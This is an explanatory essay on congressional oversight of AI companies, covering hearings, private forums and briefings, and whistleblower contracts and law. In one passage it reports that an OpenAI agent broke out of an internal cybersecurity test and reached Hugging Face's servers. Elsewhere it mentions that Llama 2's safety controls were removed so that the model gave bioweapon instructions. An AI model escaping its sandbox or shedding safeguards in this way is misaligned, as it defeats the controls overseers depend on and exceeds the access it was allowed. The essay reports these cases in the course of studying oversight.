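In a description of its structure, OpenAI later said that Altman held no equity directly but had an indirect interest through a fund run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had made a small investment in OpenAI. Blumenthal had introduced Altman at the hearing as a former president of Y Combinator, which gave senators a clue to this interest. In 2024 it also emerged that Altman was the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund, and it transferred control to someone else.

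The indirect stake was apparently small, and Altman's answer was arguably true, since owning part of a fund is different from owning shares in the companies it invests in. As with Bronston's answer about his Swiss bank account, the questioner needed to ask a follow-up: "Do you have any interest in OpenAI through a fund, a trust or another company?" A form asking about "shares, options or other stakes" would have put the same question to all three witnesses, including Marcus, whose business interests got no attention beyond Blumenthal's introduction.

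Altman told Hawley that OpenAI did not have a business model based on advertisements. Booker followed up by asking whether it ever would, and Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never." OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

### What Altman asked for and what OpenAI later supported

Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman wanted a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, safety tests that models would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. He told Graham that the agency should be able to withdraw a licence. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for future systems more powerful than those of 2023, and warned Welch that poor regulation could slow American companies and help China.

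In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and undergo outside audits, but not to obtain a licence. In a letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, the company argued that the federal government should deal with risks to national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and could drive talent out of California. It did support a federal bill to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent, though the institute's standards would have been voluntary.

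In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. That May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the country's lead, according to the Washington Post.

A preference for federal rules explains OpenAI's opposition to the California bill and fits what Altman said in 2023, but it doesn't explain why he opposed requiring federal approval before release, which was close to what he had proposed. OpenAI's main argument against federal approval was competition with China. Altman could also argue that models were not yet powerful enough to need a licence, because in 2023 he had named kinds of dangerous capability without setting a threshold for each.

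He may simply have changed his mind. But OpenAI risked very little by asking for regulation in 2023, because there was no bill to support or oppose. Blumenthal remarked at the hearing that many industries say they favour rules, "but not those rules", then said he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness from these witnesses. He could have tested that willingness by sending each company a draft law and asking which clauses it would accept.

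### Why members make speeches

Lack of time explains some of the missed questions, but members of Congress also have reasons to spend their time on other things. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park used transcripts of 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016 to measure how often members grandstand. She counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a position on policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness.

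Park had 169 trained online workers compare pairs of paragraphs and choose which was more like grandstanding. Their 30,000 comparisons produced scores for 3,000 paragraphs. Park fitted statistical models to most of these and used them to score about a million statements by members on a scale from 0 to 100. On 300 held-back paragraphs, the models' scores had a 0.70 correlation with the workers', which is high enough for studying averages but not for judging a single remark.

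She then tracked individual members over time and found that they scored about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the president's party did not control the House, and about 1.3 points higher when it did. Both effects are modest, since a member's score typically varied by about 4.3 points between Congresses. Statements by chairs scored 4.4 points lower than those of other members, though some of that gap may come from the procedural remarks chairs have to make. Park's explanation is that members who can't pass bills have less use for information and more to gain from speeches.

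Voters seem to reward grandstanding. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) quotes Park's finding that members' vote share tends to rise when they grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress. Telling members to grandstand less is therefore unlikely to work.

Park's definition includes one useful kind of question. A senator who asks a company why it hid a test result may embarrass the witness but also learn something. The definition also includes praise, and senators offered a good deal of it in May 2023, when Booker said he believed in Altman's values. A friendly speech takes as much time as a hostile one and is less likely to make the witness explain anything.

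*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how to carry them out. A hearing on a draft AI bill might therefore produce better questions than another hearing on the dangers of AI. But committees tend to call fewer researchers once they have a bill, so the chair would need to invite them deliberately.

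### Better ways to question a panel

If both parties selected witnesses jointly, a chair could not pick only allies. This subcommittee seems to have come close to that, since Senator Chris Coons thanked Blumenthal and Hawley for "working closely together" to assemble the panel. The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2022, went further, with six members from each party and one shared staff. But two parties can agree on a panel that leaves out an important view, as the discussion of the pause showed. They would do better to list the main positions among experts first and then find a witness for each.

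Senators could question witnesses in longer blocks without lengthening the hearing. Thirteen senators with seven minutes each use 91 minutes. Two 26-minute blocks, one for each party, would leave three minutes for every senator in the same total time. With 26 minutes, someone could have asked Altman what he meant in 2015, how likely he thought it was and what evidence would change his mind. The Modernization Committee held extended rounds like this, and members could follow up on each other's questions. The drawback is that members would have less time on camera.

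Staff lawyers are well suited to long blocks of questioning, because they do not have to win elections and can prepare for weeks. In the House Intelligence Committee's impeachment hearings of November 2019, each party's senior member had up to 45 minutes at the start to share with a staff lawyer. A lawyer achieves little without the extra time. In September 2018, Republicans on the Senate Judiciary Committee had a prosecutor, Rachel Mitchell, question Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault. Mitchell had to stop every five minutes for a Democratic senator's turn, and told Ford that no study recommended doing such an interview in five-minute pieces. At a hearing on AI, the lawyer would also need a technical adviser who could recognise an incomplete answer.

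Witnesses could also question one another. Marcus had to wonder aloud whether he was allowed to raise Altman's worst fear, and his raising it was one of the most useful interventions of the morning. A chair could let each witness ask each of the others one question, with two minutes for the answer. Three witnesses would have six exchanges, taking about 15 minutes. No congressional committee appears to do this routinely, but Australian courts let opposing experts testify together and question each other. Unequal access to evidence would still limit what witnesses could ask. Marcus could tell that Altman had avoided a question, but he could not have known what OpenAI's unpublished tests showed.

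Written follow-up is already common but haphazard. The published record of the May 2023 hearing lists written answers from Altman to Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Senator Thom Tillis. It lists none to Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had told him to "get back to me" on a system for paying musicians, or to Ossoff, whom he had offered a more thoughtful list of dangerous capabilities. If he did answer them, the answers are not in that record.

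To make follow-up mandatory, a committee could have staff note every promise made at the hearing, send the list to the witness within a week, and publish the replies along with any questions left unanswered. The Judiciary Committee already sends written questions to judicial nominees, who nearly always answer because they need its vote. A company executive does not need that vote, so the committee would need to get the executive's agreement to answer as part of the invitation or be ready to issue a subpoena. It could also send the witness a second set of questions a year later, asking which of the proposals made under oath the company still supports and what it has done about each.

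## Private meetings with senators: the AI Insight Forums and later briefings

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, decided that hearings were the wrong way for senators to learn about AI. He thought a format that revolves around senators' questions would not work for such a complex subject, according to VentureBeat's *Senate will get crash course in AI this fall says Schumer*. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen".

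He and three other senators, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, convened nine AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The first was a general introduction. The others covered innovation, jobs, high-risk uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, the risks of advanced AI, and national security.

More than 60 senators came to the first forum. The guests included Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. Senators could submit written questions but could not ask them aloud, so they could not follow up. The organisers kept out the press and public and promised a summary afterwards, according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*. Later forums were smaller. At the third and fourth, both on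 1 November, more than two dozen experts answered attendees' questions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

The guests held a wider range of opinions than the witnesses at Blumenthal's hearings. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office, lists the investor Marc Andreessen and an official of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. The office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Malo Bourgon, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that advanced AI would probably cause human extinction, and Martin Casado, an investor who opposes most regulation of AI models.

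Guests could also challenge each other directly. The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the first forum, reported that Tristan Harris, a critic of technology companies, said his team had spent $800 removing the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information online. Senators therefore heard a specific claim they could ask someone to test, and the company's answer to it. The public learned of the exchange only because people in the room talked to a reporter.

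Schumer told reporters about a less informative moment, when he asked everyone whether the government should have a role in regulating AI and every hand went up. As at the May hearing, companies risked nothing by supporting rules that nobody had described.

### What reached the roadmap

Schumer's office published the participants' prepared statements but no transcript of the unscripted discussions, which were the main reason for holding forums instead of hearings. Readers could still compare the statements, and a post called *Resource AI Insight Forum testimonies* pointed out that large technology companies and unions framed privacy differently. Participants did not testify under oath, and because no committee held the forums, the law against false statements to Congress may not have applied.

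In May 2024 the four organisers, as the Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap, which was a set of recommendations to the Senate's committees, not a bill. They wrote that more than 150 experts had taken part, and listed them in an appendix with links to their statements.

Its most prominent proposal was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to at least $32 billion a year. That figure came from a 2021 report by a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who also attended the first forum. The idea therefore did not come from the forums, though they may have built support for it.

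On safety, the senators asked committees to work out when the law should require tests of a model before its release. A year earlier, Altman had gone further in public by asking for mandatory tests and a licensing agency. Perhaps experts at the forums persuaded the senators that such rules were premature, or the four senators could not agree on anything stronger. We can't tell from the published statements, because they don't record which arguments changed anyone's mind.

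### The case for privacy and the case against it

The organisers argued that people speak more frankly without cameras, and that senators can learn more when they don't have to perform. Both arguments are plausible. In private, senators can admit what they don't understand, as they can in confidential questions to the Congressional Research Service, and scientists can think aloud without worrying that a headline will quote them out of context.

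Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that technology billionaires were lobbying senators behind closed doors with no questions allowed. Senator Josh Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings* reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses national AI policies, also criticised the closed format.

Game theory gives some support to the senators' objection. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can make a speaker more truthful. Suppose an AI company knows whether its next model is a major advance or a modest one. If senators expect a major advance, they will write rules that cost the company $3 billion. If investors expect a major advance, the company gains $5 billion if the model is one, but only $2 billion if it isn't, because investors soon find out.

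| The next model | Gain if investors expect a major advance | Cost if senators expect one | Net effect of announcing one in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major advance | $5 billion | $3 billion | Gain of $2 billion |
| Modest advance | $2 billion | $3 billion | Loss of $1 billion |

In public, the company does best by telling the truth in both cases. In separate private meetings, it would always promise investors a major advance and tell senators to expect a modest one, so neither audience would learn anything. The amounts are invented, and with different amounts the company might lie in public too. But the example shows why privacy can make a company less candid.

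Witnesses can also stay silent because people other than the senators are listening. A scientist at the same company may want senators to know that the risk is 20%, but will not say so if the employer is listening. A private meeting helps this scientist speak, but it also excludes outsiders who might have caught a misleading answer from a witness with a conflict of interest.

### The private briefings of 2026

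On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, invited Altman and Huang to his office the following week. His spokesperson confirmed the plans but would not disclose the agenda (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*).

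That announcement shows only that Warner planned to meet them. By September, senators from both parties were separately demanding information from OpenAI about the breach, as ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Even if Altman explained the incident to Warner privately, Warner's colleagues still needed answers. Written requests are slower, but they can produce records that other people can check.

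Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a pause in AI development, invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach. The programme included no speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

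As he left the briefing, Hinton warned that there was perhaps one year left to set limits on AI, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026). Tegmark then told Fox News Digital that he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Sanders does not appear to have published a transcript or a list of the senators who attended.

The missing record has already left room for confusion. A machine-written summary attached to Fourlis's article says that Hinton proposed shutdown mechanisms for AI models and that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul had objected on the Senate floor the day before the briefing, when he blocked a "kill switch" bill from Senator John Kennedy, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). A reader of the summary could easily conclude that the two men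 had argued at the briefing. That week Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run.

Privacy probably did little to make Hinton or Tegmark more candid, since both were already giving similar warnings on television, but it may have helped senators ask basic questions. Cotra may have been the most useful speaker for that purpose, because she could describe how investigators had reconstructed an actual event. But nobody from OpenAI was there to dispute or add to her account. Schumer's first forum had featured companies prominently, and Sanders's briefing left them out, so the choice of speakers shaped what senators heard in both cases.

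### What happened when the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

The best evidence on secrecy and candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. The Fed had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the Fed's chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had typed up the recordings first and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later extended the policy to future meetings, with a delay of five years.

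This gave researchers a rare word-for-word record of experts talking when they thought no outsider would ever read it. The researchers could compare it with what the same committee said once its members expected publication.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage made this comparison in a 2008 paper. The committee's votes were already public, so they recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal during the discussion. Members disagreed aloud less often after 1993. This fits Greenspan's warning to a House committee that year that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

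A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 has a weakness. The economy also changed, so members might have disagreed less because there was less to disagree about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) dealt with this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing newer members with veterans. Newer members have more to gain or lose from publicity, because outsiders have not yet made up their minds about them. Suppose newer members cited 30% more figures after 1993 and veterans cited 10% more. A change in the economy would affect both groups, so the extra 20 percentage points would be better evidence of an effect of publicity.

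They used software to count words and sort the discussion into topics, and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members discuss the state of the economy and can prepare their remarks. After 1993, newer members used more numbers in this part and covered a wider range of topics, relative to veterans. Hansen and colleagues call this discipline, meaning that people prepare more when others will judge their work.

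In the second part, members debate interest rates and have to respond to one another. Newer members interrupted less in this part, kept to fewer topics and used less language of disagreement. Hansen and colleagues call this conformity. Across the whole committee, meetings became more scripted and less interactive.

To find out whether discipline or conformity mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members took up the topics a member raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over what Greenspan talked about. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. But they measured only influence over the conversation, so we can't infer from their results whether the committee set better interest rates.

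### Would outside witnesses react the same way?

Some of this probably applies to AI experts. An AI scientist who expects their remarks to be published will check figures more carefully and speculate less. The conformity result also suggests that junior staff need privacy more than chief executives do, because chief executives already have established reputations.

But the Fed's officials were colleagues trying to reach a decision together. They had no product to sell and worried mainly about looking foolish or disloyal, so the Fed study can't show how a company would use a private meeting to tell senators something it would not tell investors.

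The kind of publicity differs too. The Fed's meetings remained closed after 1993, and members only had to expect that transcripts would be published five years later. The studies therefore compare permanent secrecy with delayed publication, and offer little evidence about the effect of television cameras. Their most useful lesson for a legislature is that even publication years later changes what people say, for better and worse.

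### Publishing later or in part

A committee could record a private session in full and publish the transcript after a fixed delay. With the Fed's five-year delay, transcripts of the Insight Forums would appear in late 2028, too late for most decisions about the models the participants were discussing. A one-year delay would work better for sessions with company executives, because a misleading claim would come to light while they still had to deal with Congress. Junior employees might reasonably ask for five years, because many would have changed jobs by then.

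The committee should set the publication date before anyone speaks, and agree on what it may remove, such as security details. It should also warn witnesses that a later majority might vote to publish sooner. A witness who fears a lawsuit over a non-disclosure agreement would need more protection than a delay.

A faster option is a summary without names. Three weeks after each meeting, the Fed publishes minutes that report what "most" or "a few" participants thought. A summary of an AI forum could be more precise: "Of 20 participants, seven put the chance of a serious accident within five years above 10%, and three of the seven work for AI developers." The public would learn much more from that than from a show of hands in favour of regulation. Staff from both parties should write the summary together and let participants correct the draft. A summary like this would not work for a briefing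 with three speakers, because everyone could guess who had said what. Like other anonymous evidence, it also makes a speaker's interests harder to weigh.

Committees can also hold a private session first and a public one soon afterwards. The Bank of England separates its records in a similar way. After eight years, it publishes transcripts of the meetings at which its rate-setters explain their decisions, but not of their earlier exploratory discussions. In a legislature, the private session would help members find out which questions are worth asking. After the exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg, for example, a committee could have called Meta to a public hearing and asked whether it had tried removing Llama 2's safety controls before release, what the model had then produced, and who had seen the results.

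However, the company also learns from the private session which questions to prepare for. The committee can limit the problem by requesting the records before the private session and keeping its own transcript, so that members at the public hearing can ask about any answer that has changed.

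## Former employees as witnesses, and the contracts that restrain them

Members can press a company harder once someone who has worked there tells them where to look. Blumenthal's subcommittee called four such people for the last of its six AI hearings, on 17 September 2024. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked at Facebook, now Meta, on election interference and responsible AI. All four testified under oath, according to Hendrix's 2024 transcript.

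### What the former insiders added

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told senators about a security problem that no executive had volunteered. He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI often promised customers a release date first and then fitted the safety work into the time left.

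Sixteen months earlier, Sam Altman had told the same subcommittee that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release. Hawley read that statement to Toner and asked if it was accurate. She said it could accurately describe the company's activities, but the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. She explained that a company can truthfully say it has a safety team whether that team helps design a product or first sees it two weeks before launch. Toner was speaking of the industry in general, but her answer gave Hawley follow-up questions that nobody had asked Altman.

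*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) describes a gap between what people say inside AI companies and what policymakers hear. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as smart as a person. Toner said that policymakers often dismissed this as science fiction or marketing, while many of the companies' own scientists expected to succeed within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many of these scientists also thought that success could end in disaster, possibly human extinction.

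Toner's footnotes quote Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressing the same fear in public. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether an executive who talks this way is sincere or advertising, whereas Toner had heard what researchers said when they were not promoting anything. She used only the words "many" and "some", and no senator asked her for numbers.

Blumenthal invited the witnesses to predict, if they wished, when AI would be as smart as people. In the hearing's clearest forecast, Saunders said he had put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more, and that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar figures.

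Mitchell said that nobody gets promoted for preventing a scandal, so safety staff seldom rise high enough to change a company. Harris said that while chief executives were publicly asking for regulation, lobbyists in California persuaded legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which made a legal duty optional.

The four disagreed on some points. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. Harris criticised Hugging Face, Mitchell's current employer, for hosting versions of an image model trained on data that included images of child abuse. Mitchell replied that she hadn't known and offered to follow up. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official page for the hearing, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists her only as a former Google scientist, though Blumenthal mentioned her current job when he introduced her.

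Toner's testimony was weakest on OpenAI's internal safeguards, the subject she knew best. She had written that she learned at OpenAI "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples, both from press reports. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4o a day before a Google event, amid staff concerns about rushed safety work. She had left OpenAI's board before the GPT-4o launch.

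Her answer contained only what newspapers had already reported. Blumenthal said he respected the limits on what she could discuss in public and did not press her. A closed session would have let her describe what she had seen herself, and a subpoena would have given her a stronger defence if OpenAI objected.

### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. The equity "vests" in stages, and employees who leave normally keep what has vested. Saunders testified that every employee leaving OpenAI received a non-disparagement agreement and risked losing all their equity if they refused to sign. Those who signed and later criticised the company could also lose it, according to a letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024).

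The ban on criticism lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it, as Vox reported in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A committee could therefore interview a former employee who voiced no complaints and not learn that the person had agreed not to criticize the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He risked about $2 million in equity, according to Time, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but a non-disclosure agreement from when he joined still barred him from revealing its confidential information.

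Vox first reported the provision in mid-May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity, though he may not have read every clause. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to do so was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

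On 23 May OpenAI apologised and promised not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not the former employee had signed. It also released former staff from non-disparagement agreements unless the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A week of press coverage led to these changes, which no employee could have won alone without risking their savings.

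The non-disclosure agreements remained. In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's contracts had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI told senators that month that its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency, and that it had opened an anonymous hotline in March. Warren then asked in her letter whether the handbook or the contract would prevail if the two conflicted, which an employee would need to know before speaking to a committee.

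### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

A contract dispute reached Congress more directly in 2025. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until 2017, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, that March. Meta said the book broke the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement and took her to arbitration, a private process in which a paid decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a judge.

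On 12 March an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging Meta. She had not taken part in the proceeding. The order concerned her contract, and the arbitrator did not decide whether the book was true.

She testified on 9 April anyway, before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. She said under oath that Meta had worked with Chinese officials on censorship tools while trying to enter the Chinese market, and had briefed them on AI. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", and said that its past interest in China was public knowledge and that it does not operate its services there. It has also said that it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that she agreed to the clause voluntarily.

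Hawley said Meta was threatening her with damages of $50,000 for each breach. At that rate, ten critical interviews could cost her $500,000, even if everything she said was true. The arbitration order did not stop her from testifying, but it still applied if she repeated her claims to a journalist the next day.

### Can a contract stop someone from testifying to Congress?

US law gives a witness more protection at some stages than at others.

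1. **The witness accepts an invitation.** No general federal statute cancels a private contract that would bar voluntary testimony to Congress, so the company can sue. But in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987) the Supreme Court confirmed that a court may refuse to enforce a promise if the harm to the public outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In 1996 an appeals court used similar reasoning to stop the drug company Astra from enforcing settlements that barred employees from talking to the federal agency that investigates job discrimination. A court would probably treat testimony to Congress in much the same way, but the witness may have to be sued to find out.

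2. **The committee issues a subpoena.** The witness now has a legal duty to answer, and a private contract is not normally a valid excuse for refusing. Many non-disclosure agreements also make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. A friendly subpoena therefore greatly strengthens the witness's defence. It covers answers to the committee's questions and documents the committee has demanded, but not a television interview afterwards or a folder of files that nobody requested.

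3. **The company tries to silence the witness.** Threatening someone to keep them from testifying can be a federal crime, because the laws against witness tampering and obstruction cover congressional inquiries. Prosecutors have to prove improper intent, and a lawyer's letter that politely reminds a former employee of a contract may frighten the person without breaking the law.

4. **The company punishes the witness afterwards.** A subpoena does not protect anyone's job. Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", so an employer can fire them for any reason that a law does not forbid. Whether it can fire someone for testifying depends on the subject of the testimony.

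Several laws protect private-sector employees from retaliation, but each has gaps. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to a member or committee of Congress. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to block reports to the SEC, but it does not cover reports to Congress. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets someone reveal a trade secret to a government official to report a suspected violation of law, but only in confidence, which rules out an open hearing.

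### Dangers that break no law

These protections mostly cover people who report lawbreaking, and Toner pointed out that few laws govern AI development. Suppose a researcher sees internal tests suggesting a 20% chance that a new model will help someone make a biological weapon. If no law forbids releasing such a model, the researcher has no violation to report. Toner said a potential whistleblower has to guess whether a safety problem is enough of a financial issue to report to the SEC.

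*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw the OpenAI agent's escape onto Hugging Face's servers and warned the government. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even when nobody has broken a law, but that statute does not cover employees of private companies. According to the paper, states generally protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

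The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the federal employees' standard to AI companies. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a danger, including to a member or committee of Congress. It would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to arbitrate retaliation disputes. More than 20 public-interest groups urged Congress to pass it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025).

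It is less clear that the bill would protect a forecast. In 2008 a federal appeals court considered the dismissal of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that understaffing endangered the public. The court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and how serious it would be, and that a speculative danger does not qualify. Saunders's estimate gives a likelihood and a time, but a company could argue that a 10% chance within three years is speculative in the court's sense. An employee would be safer also reporting the test result that led to the estimate.

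The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and PolicySoup's page on the bill still listed it as being in committee in July 2026. It does not appear to have become law by early December. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually completes in December. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections.

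California already has a narrower law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report a danger, but only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so a product engineer who discovers such a risk may have no protection under it.

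Sayidali and her co-writers prefer the federal bill's lower threshold but argued in August 2026 that the bill still misses some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. A month earlier, they and Mark Gitau had warned in a more detailed analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), that the bill could leave out both evaluators whom companies hire on contract to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

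Both omissions matter to legislators. Contract evaluators may know a model's dangerous abilities better than most of the company's staff, and they depend on the company for their next contract. The June amendment would cover contractors. States have also passed AI laws faster than Congress, so an employee may well have a state violation to report and no federal one. Sayidali and her co-writers campaign for stronger protection and so look for gaps, but these two follow from the bill's wording, however dangerous one thinks AI is.

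### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A trade secret is valuable information that a business protects from competitors, such as a training method that took two years and $100 million to develop. The law protects it only if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as using non-disclosure agreements. A company that let every departing researcher describe its methods could lose its lead and its right to sue anyone who copied those methods.

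Secrecy can also protect the public. If OpenAI's access controls were as weak as Saunders said, an exact description of the flaw would have helped thieves while it remained open. At the hearing, Mitchell declined to explain in public how to search training data for abusive images, because criminals might be watching, and offered to tell Blumenthal privately. Even the insiders who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter agreed that companies may protect their trade secrets.

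Companies also want staff to argue freely among themselves. A researcher who expects a colleague to quote an internal message to a Senate committee may stop writing down doubts, much as Federal Reserve officials spoke less freely once they expected their words to be published. Safety would suffer if people stopped recording bad news.

These arguments support non-disclosure agreements much better than non-disparagement agreements. Someone who says "I think this company is reckless" doesn't reveal a training method or help a thief. A mutual promise not to criticise can help two sides settle a dispute, but a company has little reason to demand one from every departing employee, and even less reason to forbid them to mention the agreement.

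A committee can protect most legitimate secrets and still get the evidence. Saunders could describe the type of flaw and its dates in a public hearing, then give the technical details in a closed session with a security specialist present. The committee would also need secure storage and a rule on who may see the transcript, because a company is unlikely to trust a committee that leaks.

### How far to rely on a former insider

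Former employees' knowledge goes out of date. Saunders left OpenAI seven months before he testified, and he predicted that the company would say it was improving. He could establish that its security had been weak, but not that it still was. Wynn-Williams had left Facebook more than seven years before she testified. She linked the company's early briefings to reports that China's military was using Llama, Meta's AI model, which came out about six years after she left. She could describe the briefings from experience, but not Llama's later use. Members should ask former insiders when they last saw the evidence themselves.

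Many have also left on bad terms. Blumenthal said all four of his witnesses had left AI companies over concerns about safety, which oversimplified their departures. Toner had voted to remove Altman as chief executive and lost her board seat when he returned. Google fired Mitchell in 2021, saying she had broken its rules by moving files outside the company. These disputes may have involved real problems at the companies, but they also gave both women a reason to remember their former colleagues unfavourably.

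A witness's grievance matters less when someone can check the witness's claims. The Food and Drug Administration did not have to decide whether Jeffrey Wigand resented Brown & Williamson, because he told its investigators where to find the patent. Similarly, a committee could ask OpenAI for its records of who had access to GPT-4 and when the company fixed the flaws, and ask another engineer the same questions.

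Witnesses may also have acquired new interests. Harris advised a group that promotes technology laws in California and had helped write two bills that were awaiting the governor's signature when he testified. Toner's research centre got its founding grant from Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and had previously employed her. Some former insiders join a competitor. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities when he resigned in 2024, then went to Anthropic. Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, as Fortune (2025) reported, and one of them also worked at Anthropic. Criticism of OpenAI could benefit Anthropic even if the critics sincerely believed it.

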